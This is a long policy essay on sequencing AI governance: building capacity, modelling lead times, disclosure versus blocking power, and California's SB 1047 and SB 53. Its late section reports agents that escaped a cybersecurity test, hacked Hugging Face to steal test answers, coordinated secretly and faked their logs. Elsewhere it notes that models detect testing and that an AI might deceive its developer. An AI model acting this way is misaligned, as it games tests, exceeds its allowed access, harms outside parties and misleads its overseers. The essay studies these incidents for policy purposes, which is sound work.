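A preview version of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Even a pessimist who rejects this assumption has reason to want well-informed officials, and so to support building capacity. But the advice to hold off on strict regulation depends on something like it, because someone who expects disaster has little reason to wait.

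The early measures include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security at AI companies and faster hiring of experts. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on them. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, they think the 5% chance that it proves useful justifies it. In a shorter statement of the argument, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

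They also expect the measures to cost companies very little. Under the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. The spending argument works less well for political capital. A legislature has limited time and votes, and using them on hiring reform leaves fewer for a testing law.

Libertarians object that a government with new regulatory tools will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that most of the early measures give officials little power to abuse. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, citing the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. They think the government used powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The emergency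 halting orders in the SAFE AI Act therefore go beyond the preparation they recommend.

A reader commenting on Bullock's article raised the harder problem of when a government should use the capacity it has built. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they offer no test for recognising that moment. A government could agree with all four assumptions and still not know whether Amodei was right to call for binding rules two months after their essay came out. Capacity would at least give it officials who could examine the question.

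### Does technical change make detailed law premature?

Winter and Bullock say that nobody knows enough yet about transformative AI. Leicht argues more specifically that the technical basis of AI changes too often for comprehensive law. His main example is the EU AI Act, whose drafters first concentrated on deployed systems, such as software for a particular use. When powerful general-purpose models became more important, the drafters added computing thresholds and pre-release duties. Developers then began to improve results by letting models compute for longer when answering, and to release models in frequent updates. Neither change fitted the new provisions well, so the EU had to adjust them through a code of practice.

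Leicht finds no early sign that legislators could use to judge which approach will last. Spending on computing power reveals little, because the same chips can serve many methods. Research breakthroughs sometimes become public only when a company has already built them into a product. Waiting for effects on the economy takes too long. Leicht supports transparency rules and stronger state capacity, though he doubts that small demands win committed political allies. He is sceptical of laws that take effect only when a condition is met. He concluded that nobody yet knew enough for comprehensive regulation, but he opposed a moratorium on state laws because events might suddenly require action.

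The events of 2026 partly support his view. He had described AI as moving towards agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, starting in fields such as software engineering, and METR's measurements since then fit that description. But he also thought these agents might depend less on pretraining, and OpenAI's gains from pretraining have since sped up sharply. If a legislature had relied on his description in 2025 and stopped paying attention to pretraining, its law would have looked dated within a year.

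The EU's experience with incident reporting also supports him, because it shows that detailed rules written early can fail even while the law is in force. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason for the failure to report.

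Other developments weaken the case for waiting. The sudden need for action that Leicht allowed for is now much closer. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, although the process might not be quick. Several questions before Congress also depend little on technical methods. A regulator needs the same staff, access and authority whether progress comes from pretraining or from longer computation. Leicht's argument is therefore strong against a statute that lists specific tests and thresholds, but much weaker against one that creates a competent regulator and lets it revise the details.

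### An illustrative model

A small calculation can show why speed might affect detailed rules and general capacity differently. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A government should prepare a measure now if

c < (1 − q) × P(W < L) × H

Here c is the cost of preparing now, and q is the chance that the measure becomes obsolete before anyone needs it. W is the warning time, from clear evidence of a danger to the harm itself, L is the lead time, and P(W < L) is the chance that the warning time is shorter. H is the harm that the measure would avert if it were ready and still useful, discounted for the chance that the danger never appears.

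If the warning time is longer than the lead time, the government can wait for the evidence and still be ready. Preparing early helps only if the harm would otherwise arrive before the measure is ready and the measure still works.

We assume a lead time of 24 months, the figure Transformer used for how long legislation might take after a danger signal appeared. This may be optimistic for some measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the evaluation methods and certified assessors needed for federal oversight as a "multi-year build".

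Assume the warning time follows an exponential distribution, so that once the evidence is clear, the harm has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't arrived already. If the mean warning time is m months and the measure is ready 24 months after the evidence is clear, the harm comes first with probability 1 − e^(−24/m). Suppose faster AI progress cuts the mean from 36 months to 12 and also makes measures go out of date sooner.

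| | Mean warning time of 36 months | Mean warning time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the warning is too short | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Detailed rule: chance of becoming obsolete | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Detailed rule: multiplier on H | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| General capacity: chance of becoming obsolete | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| General capacity: multiplier on H | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The multiplier is the largest share of H that the government should pay. If H is 100, a detailed rule that costs 37 is worth preparing only when progress is slow, while general capacity that costs 50 is worth building only when progress is fast. Fast progress makes late action more dangerous in both cases. It also makes the detailed rule more likely to become obsolete, which slightly outweighs the added danger of acting late. General capacity, such as trained staff and secure testing facilities, remains useful for longer.

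### What would reverse the result

The fall from 0.39 to 0.35 is small, and modest changes to the assumptions undo it. If the rule's chance of becoming obsolete rose only to 0.5, its multiplier would increase to 0.43. At about 0.55, the multiplier would stay at 0.39. Drafters can influence a rule's chance of becoming obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. They recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can, though this sacrifices some democratic control.

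Faster progress may also increase the harm itself. If H grew by 13% or more as progress sped up, the detailed rule would be worth at least as much as before. A shorter lead time has a similar effect. With a lead time of 12 months, which is how long SB 53 took, faster progress raises the rule's multiplier from 0.23 to 0.25.

The shape of the distribution of warning times matters even more. Suppose the warning time were always 36 months in the slow case and 12 in the fast one. With a 24-month lead time, the government would have no reason to prepare early in the slow case, because it could wait for the evidence. In the fast case, waiting would always leave it too late, and the multipliers would be 0.4 for the rule and 0.8 for capacity. Speed would therefore strengthen the case for preparing both early. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to know which distribution is realistic.

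Other changes to the model strengthen the case against writing detailed rules early. In the model, an obsolete rule is useless but harmless, whereas Dickinson and Frazier expect it to stay in force and do damage. If that damage were 20 when H is 100, the most a government should pay for the rule would be 35 in the slow case and 23 in the fast one.

Testing without blocking power may avert less harm than a binding rule, which weakens the case for capacity. If a rule and a capacity measure cost the same, capacity is the better choice in the slow case only if it averts at least 89% as much harm as the rule would. In the fast case, it needs to avert only half as much. Some of capacity's benefit would come from shortening the lead times of later rules. If trained staff and existing test facilities cut a future rule's lead time from 24 months to 12, the chance of that rule coming too late would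 fall from 0.86 to 0.63 in the fast case.

Under this model, faster capability change can strengthen the case for building governance capacity early and weaken the case for writing detailed rules early. The case for early detailed rules does not weaken, however, if the rules are easy to update, quick to adopt or aimed at a harm that grows with capability.

### Option value and irreversible technology

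Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Dickinson and Frazier want to keep legal options open because statutes are hard to repeal. But doing so may leave a government with fewer choices about the technology if people come to depend on AI systems in ways they can't reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study that second kind of irreversibility. In their economic model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In a simplified form, a planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when

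N − O > p × [O/(r − gₒ) + (d − 1) × N/(r − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. Each year there is a chance p that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, after which the yearly damage is d times N. The left side is the sector's gain this year from switching. The right side is the expected loss over all future years, which combines the lost output of the old technology with the net damage from the new one.

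The best path is gradual because as years pass without a disaster, the planner grows more confident, p falls, and more sectors switch. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, society initially puts the chance that a disaster will come at 20%, and p starts at half a percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

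The last term of the formula explains why a better technology should spread more slowly. With a discount rate of 4%, the planner multiplies this year's net damage by about 71 if the technology grows at 2.6%, and by 500 if it grows at 3.8%, because the damage grows along with the technology. Faster growth also makes the benefits of later years so large that a short delay gives up relatively little. This supports the precautionary argument that delay and disaster are not symmetrical.

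The conclusion depends on the size of the damage. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth means the sector should adopt it sooner. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay. In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. A regulator can improve the outcome by making the most dangerous sectors wait and letting the others choose when to adopt.

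Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, limited trials become more valuable, which favours Lindblom's small steps. Their model covers how fast to adopt a technology, not how much a government should spend on testers. They also note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the best policy. In that case, people who mainly want AI's benefits sooner would also have a reason to pay for skilled regulators.

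## Choosing the first measures and what each prepares for

A government that decides to prepare early must still choose where to start. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations for managing the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. It looked for measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring other benefits if the danger never appears. It ruled out measures that penalise cautious companies and countries, or that create a regulator someone is likely to misuse.

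A planner who accepts all 23 still has to rank them. Six criteria help with that:

- how long its lead time is
- how many other measures need it first
- what it costs companies and the public if it proves unnecessary
- how soon technical change could make it obsolete
- how easily a later government could reverse it
- how likely it is to pass

### How the criteria conflict

The measure that needs the earliest start is often not the easiest to pass. California's disclosure law took 12 months, so a government could begin a similar one a year before needing it. Verification technology, which would let governments check how a data centre uses its chips without seeing the company's secrets, will take much longer. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. A legislature that picks whatever can pass this year will tend to choose disclosure, although a year's delay does more harm to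 verification research.

Rules that stay relevant as AI changes can be slow to write or hard to plan around. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a threshold based on training compute can become outdated. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. An agency could also keep updating a threshold for models, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that American agencies must give notice, take comments and justify each change to a binding rule. These steps slow updates, but they also make the rules more predictable and give companies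 less chance to shape them in private.

The harm done by an unnecessary rule is hard to see. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that compliance costs favour large companies over startups and that nobody can count the research that never happened. They warn that planners can underrate this burden because a failure to prepare for a disaster would be obvious to everyone, and that an appeal to catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of precaution.

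Measures that are easy to reverse are also less durable. An agency can start a voluntary testing programme without a vote in Congress, but the next administration can end it just as easily. Statutes last longer because new ones are hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and conclude that if Congress broadly displaced state AI laws, it probably would not reverse the decision or replace those laws soon. Reversibility therefore matters most for decisions that remove options. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, gives two examples from outside legislation: nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, or advanced chips once they have left the country.

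Policymakers can also have goals that conflict. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* points out that when many companies develop AI, a failure at one may do less damage, but the regulator has more companies to watch.

One way to handle so many conflicts is to score each option. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes weighing harm reduction against experts' estimates of cost and the public's view of what is politically viable. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates, to find a varied set of policies worth considering. Scores help compare options that work independently, but a total score can hide that a high-scoring measure does nothing until another one exists.

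It is therefore better to work out the dependencies and lead times first, since they determine when each measure has to start. Burden, obsolescence and reversibility matter more for how to write the measure. If a measure is unlikely to pass, an agency or a voluntary programme may need to begin the work while the legislature debates.

### What each measure needs and makes possible

In June the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* provision by provision and concluded that the duties it lists form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, the blueprint would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but hardly anyone is yet qualified to audit a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds another prerequisite, a body that sets standards for the auditors, inspects their work and can revoke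 their credentials.

The table applies the same approach to ten measures. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. "Shutdown authority" means the power to halt a model in an emergency, and "blocking power" here means the routine power to refuse a release after testing. Published lead times are mostly vague, so the entries marked "est." are rough estimates.

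| Measure | What it needs beforehand | What it makes possible | Approximate lead time | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A set format, a place to file and someone to rule on redactions | Outside scrutiny and better-informed rules later | 12 months, as in California | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Incident reporting | A definition of a reportable incident, a deadline and a named recipient | Knowledge of what goes wrong in use | 1 year for the duty (est.), but possibly over 4 for the definition | Institute for Security and Technology |
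| Whistleblower channels | Legal protection and an office that can keep secrets | A check on what companies leave out of their reports | 1 year (est.), since other industries offer templates | Institute for Security and Technology, Winter and Bullock |
| Government technical staff | Money, faster hiring and competitive pay | Any measure that requires officials to judge a model | Years | Winter and Bullock, IFP |
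| Test standards | Expert staff, access to models and agreed measurements | Comparable reports, audits and decisions that hold up in court | Years | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Accredited evaluators | Test standards and a body to certify and inspect evaluators | Regular independent assessment | Years | Institute for Security and Technology, *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Model-weight security | Security guidelines and help from intelligence agencies | A delayed release that thieves can't undo | 1 to 3 years (est.) | Winter and Bullock, IFP |
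| Chip tracking | Sales records, plus new hardware to check how buyers use the chips | Knowledge of who can train large models, and agreements that each side can verify | 1 year for sales records (est.), years for the hardware | IFP, LawAI |
| Shutdown authority | A statute, safeguards against abuse and a fast way to reach companies | Time to respond in an emergency | Days to months after the statute passes (est.) | Winter and Bullock on the risk of abuse |
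| Blocking power | A statute, staff, test standards and evaluators | Stopping a dangerous model before release | 15 to 27 months in the example below | Institute for Security and Technology |

Staff matter for more rows of the table than any other measure does. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. Money alone may not be enough, and OpenAI wants the centre to have the fast hiring powers that Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that these powers would not close the gap between government and industry pay. Because few people outside the AI companies have the expertise, the government may have to hire from those companies, and it would then also need rules on conflicts of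 interest.

Blocking a model's release achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Weight security is still easy to overlook because it doesn't give regulators any information about the model. Winter and Bullock recommend that the US government write voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does with its suppliers' cybersecurity. The government could do this before an AI licensing law is passed.

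Even a secure block only delays the spread of a model's capabilities. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with downloadable weights trail the frontier by about eight months. A government that blocks a model because of its hacking ability therefore has roughly that long to repair vulnerable software before a similar model appears elsewhere. If it hasn't organised the repairs in advance, it could waste much of the delay.

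### A schedule with overlapping steps

Suppose a government wants independent evaluators to assess frontier models under a binding law. Passing the law takes 12 months, writing test standards 12, accrediting the evaluators 9, and completing the first assessment 3. These numbers are illustrative, and 12 months is optimistic for the standards. Work on standards and accreditation could wait until the law passes, or the government and the companies could start both voluntarily while the legislature debates.

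| Step | If the work waits for the statute | If it starts alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months 0–12 | Months 0–12 |
| Test standards | Months 12–24 | Months 0–12 |
| Accreditation | Months 12–21 | Months 0–9 |
| First assessment | Months 24–27 | Months 12–15 |

The totals depend on the longest of the steps that overlap:

waiting: 12 + max(12, 9) + 3 = 27 months

alongside: max(12, 12, 9) + 3 = 15 months

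The early start saves a year without making any step faster. That year is three doublings if AI time horizons double every four months. A government that began in January 2027 would finish its first assessment in April 2028 instead of April 2029. The earlier estimates of when AI could do month-long software tasks ran to January 2028, or to autumn 2028 with measurement error included. The overlapping schedule misses the first date but could meet the second, while the waiting schedule misses both.

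Accreditation finishes three months before the standards do, so speeding it up wouldn't shorten the schedule. Passing the statute faster wouldn't shorten the overlapping schedule either, unless the standards also finished sooner. If the standards took two years, the total would be 39 months without the early start and 27 months with it, so starting early would still save a year.

The example assumes that accreditation can proceed while the standards are in draft. If evaluators must wait for the final text, the totals rise to 36 and 24 months. Using government evaluators would avoid accreditation and bring the totals back to 27 and 15 months, if the staff are already in place. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks Congress should consider this option. Governments use private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with federal cloud services, but there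 are only about five frontier developers to assess. Government evaluators would also work closer to classified information and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assess.

Starting voluntarily has risks. The final statute may differ from the draft standards. If corrections take r months, the overlapping schedule takes 15 + r months, which is still faster if r is less than 12. The legislature may also reject the bill, leaving the government with standards that companies could ignore, although *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that customers, investors and insurers could put some pressure on those companies in the meantime.

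A more serious risk is that companies shape the standards while nobody has authority over them. They have most of the expertise, and whoever defines a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final text to the public body. These safeguards need some staff from the start, which is a reason to hire before writing standards. The institute also warns that agencies often underdeliver when they build several unfamiliar functions at once, all competing for the same few experts.

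### Matching policies to kinds of evidence

A schedule shows when a measure can be ready, but not what evidence should trigger its use. Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecasts range from the next few years to the middle of the century, and the forecasting methods have little track record, so Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to plan around a date. They separate what AI can do from how widely people use it and how it changes society, and match each type of policy to the evidence that matters for it.

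Security rules should be based on what models have been shown to do. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem even before its developer releases it, so officials need access to models before release and the skill to test them. They should also consider whether a model's abilities give attackers a real advantage, since practical obstacles may remain. For these rules, Sarma and colleagues would plan on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared could do far more harm than building test facilities too early.

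Economic policy can respond to observed effects, such as job losses, falling wages and changes in productivity. These effects usually build up over years, so a government has time to measure them and adjust. Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

As noted earlier, governments have more time to react to job losses than to cyberattacks. But Sarma and colleagues add that it is too late to set up a response once people are losing their jobs. Retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change employers take years to set up. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, there might also be too few new jobs to retrain people for. A government can therefore wait until it sees job losses before spending the money, but it has to build the programmes much sooner.

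The security half of the proposal relies on tests to demonstrate a capability, which is a weakness because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Finding a dangerous ability is good grounds for action, but a negative result is much weaker grounds for relaxing.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, divides risks by how well documented they are. Governments would adopt safeguards at once for harms already happening, such as fraud, and monitor emerging risks against thresholds. Xavier wants some controls to take effect automatically when a threshold is crossed, whereas Sarma and colleagues would treat the crossing as a reason to reassess. One of their example thresholds is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help. METR's latest measurements are already at about one week, so governments that planned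 for slow progress may have to reassess soon.

### Does information have to come first?

Many people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI agree that governments should start by collecting information. Winter and Bullock would begin with disclosure and reporting duties and add audits once those work. They argue that officials who handle modest reports now will be better at handling sensitive ones later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, recommends transparency, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm. It favors policies that generate evidence for later policies.

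Disclosure is also easy to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it the part of OpenAI's blueprint that is most ready to implement, because companies already publish safety frameworks and Congress could copy the reporting formats in California's law and the EU's code of practice.

However, officials can't compare companies' reports if the companies test for the same danger in different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore considers measurement, not disclosure, the foundation for everything else. In American cybersecurity law, the duty to report came before the definitions it depends on. Congress passed an act in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the government still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents they must report.

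In other cases, governments lack the authority to act. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock noted that a company could probably have released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without warning and without breaking any law. People already knew the model was dangerous, because Anthropic had said so. Under OpenAI's blueprint, government experts would test the most capable models but could only recommend changes, and a developer could publish the experts' findings and release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could work for most risks but calls it the design's weakest point for catastrophic ones, since suing a company afterwards can't undo the damage.

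Some measures, such as tracking chip sales, hardly depend on companies' safety disclosures. LawAI explains that chips are a convenient point of control because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs 80–95% of AI chips, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the advanced ones, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. However, restrictions on chips affect medical research as much as weapons research and may push buyers towards other suppliers or more efficient methods. Keeping sales records avoids most of these problems, so it is a better first step than building controls into the chips.

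Hardware and biological defences have the strongest case for starting early. According to IFP, a good cluster for testing verification technology might cost tens of millions of dollars, and the technology would then have to withstand attempts to cheat it. The Lawfare article contrasts biological threats with Mythos, which Mozilla and other software makers used privately to find and fix vulnerabilities. They may have needed only a few weeks' head start, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take much longer. IFP proposes spending $80 million a year on a system to test wastewater, travellers and hospital samples for new pathogens. The system would also help against natural pandemics, so the case for it doesn't depend on what AI companies report.

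Information should therefore come first for rules that judge individual models, because a government shouldn't ban or license a model on the basis of tests it has never seen. But work on hardware, biological defences and weight security can start immediately. Disclosure rules are quick to set up, so passing them first does little harm if the slower work begins at the same time. If a legislature can pass only one bill, a disclosure bill that also pays for staff and test standards is better than one that only requires disclosure.

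### Signs of a bad first choice

The clearest warning sign is a report that no official can use. Winter and Bullock say that American states generally can't process detailed confidential reports securely and would get little value from them. They think states should require only public disclosure and leave confidential reporting to the federal government. Before creating a reporting duty, legislators should be able to name the office that will read the reports and at least one decision that a report could change.

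A related mistake is to let companies decide how they are scrutinized. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide which parts to withhold. The annual auditor would then check mainly whether the developer had followed its framework, so a company with an undemanding one could pass easily. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could check whether anything important is missing.

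Legislators should also consider what happens when the agency falls behind on testing. OpenAI proposes letting a developer release a model without penalty if the government misses its testing deadline for any reason. The rule would then be weakest when the agency had the most work. The Institute for Security and Technology instead proposes a limited extension, which would keep pressure on the agency without making release automatic.

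Another bad first step is removing existing protections before their replacement works. A federal law can preempt state rules on the day it takes effect, while the federal tests meant to replace them may be years away. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal system is running.

LawAI suggests checking, for any measure, whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce it, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. It argues that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because the public believes in protection that doesn't exist and only honest companies bear the cost. It also notes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty. A government that can't afford both inspectors and a campaign for larger fines should therefore hire the inspectors first.

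## What happened when California started with transparency

California started with disclosure, but it hadn't planned to. Governor Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill, and within a year of the disclosure law taking effect, legislators were again proposing most of the duties in that bill. The case therefore allows a rough comparison between the order California followed and the one it rejected.

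### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training began. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

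If a model caused serious harm or an imminent danger to the public, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against the bill, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Eight members of Congress from California also urged a veto. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in their letter.

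Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted more evidence about where AI was heading. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection looks weak in hindsight, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It differs from SB 1047 much more in what companies must do than in which companies it covers.

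### How verification dropped out

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In the group's June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Companies would design their own ways of managing risk, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would check the companies' claims. The experts also warned, in a point that mattered a year later, that a capable AI system might deceive its developer and get around safety controls, so oversight had to cover internal testing as well as released products.

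SB 53 started in early 2025 as a narrow bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. After the experts reported, Wiener added requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. A California State Senate press release described the expanded bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

In early September 2025, days before the final votes, Wiener accepted a series of amendments that scaled back the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

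| Provision | Before the September amendments | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the law's scope | The Attorney General could change a definition by regulation | The Department of Technology makes annual recommendations to the legislature |
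| Reportable incidents | Some categories included incidents without actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The audits attracted the most attention, but they wouldn't have started until 2030, so keeping them would have made no difference in 2026. The narrower definition of an incident mattered much sooner. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out, for example, that under the final text a company need not report the theft of a model unless someone is hurt.

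These amendments removed much of the "verify" from the experts' principle but kept most of the "trust". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the state was left to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find violations. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". He signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

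### A year of disclosure

Supporters expected disclosure to supply what Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the "information infrastructure" for future policy. Under SB 53, the public gets each large developer's safety framework and a transparency report with every new frontier model. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models a company uses internally. The legislature gets an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

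The first annual summary and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's scope aren't due until 1 January 2027. Legislators introduced their next round of AI bills in December 2026, before either was due. Outsiders can't easily find out what state officials learned in the meantime, because the law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests.

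The most detailed study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026 to guide the state in implementing it. The study lists basic choices that California still had to make ten months after the law took effect, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It also reports that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now well documented, since AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But the best-known of those cases became public without any help from SB 53.

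Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, but they also want California to get enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Their favourable view of the approach deserves some caution, because the study's lead writer and Cuéllar also worked on the expert report that proposed it.

At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. That is a poor result for a transparency law. A published framework shows what the company has promised, but someone still has to check whether it follows through.

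### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the test's answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of them found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

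SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
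- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The attack caused no known injuries and no known damage on a catastrophic scale, which rules out the first three. The fourth is harder to rule out, because it requires no actual harm and investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably didn't apply, since this test was meant to measure hacking. Whether OpenAI had to report would then depend on whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a stricter regulator could plausibly have decided that it did. The gap therefore came partly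 from the law's wording and partly from how officials interpreted it.

The law's other duties hardly helped. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, and OpenAI was still testing these models, so it didn't have to publish one yet. The confidential summaries cover models in internal use, but they are only summaries, and the public can't see whether they contained a warning.

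In August OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The proposed definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack, so a different kind of failure might fall outside it too.

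OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. An executive interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that new rules would also burden rivals with fewer resources. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but the timing shows that the attack changed its public position when seven months of transparency rules had not.

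### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, offered "multiple state pathways" for dealing with the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said that California could have started setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

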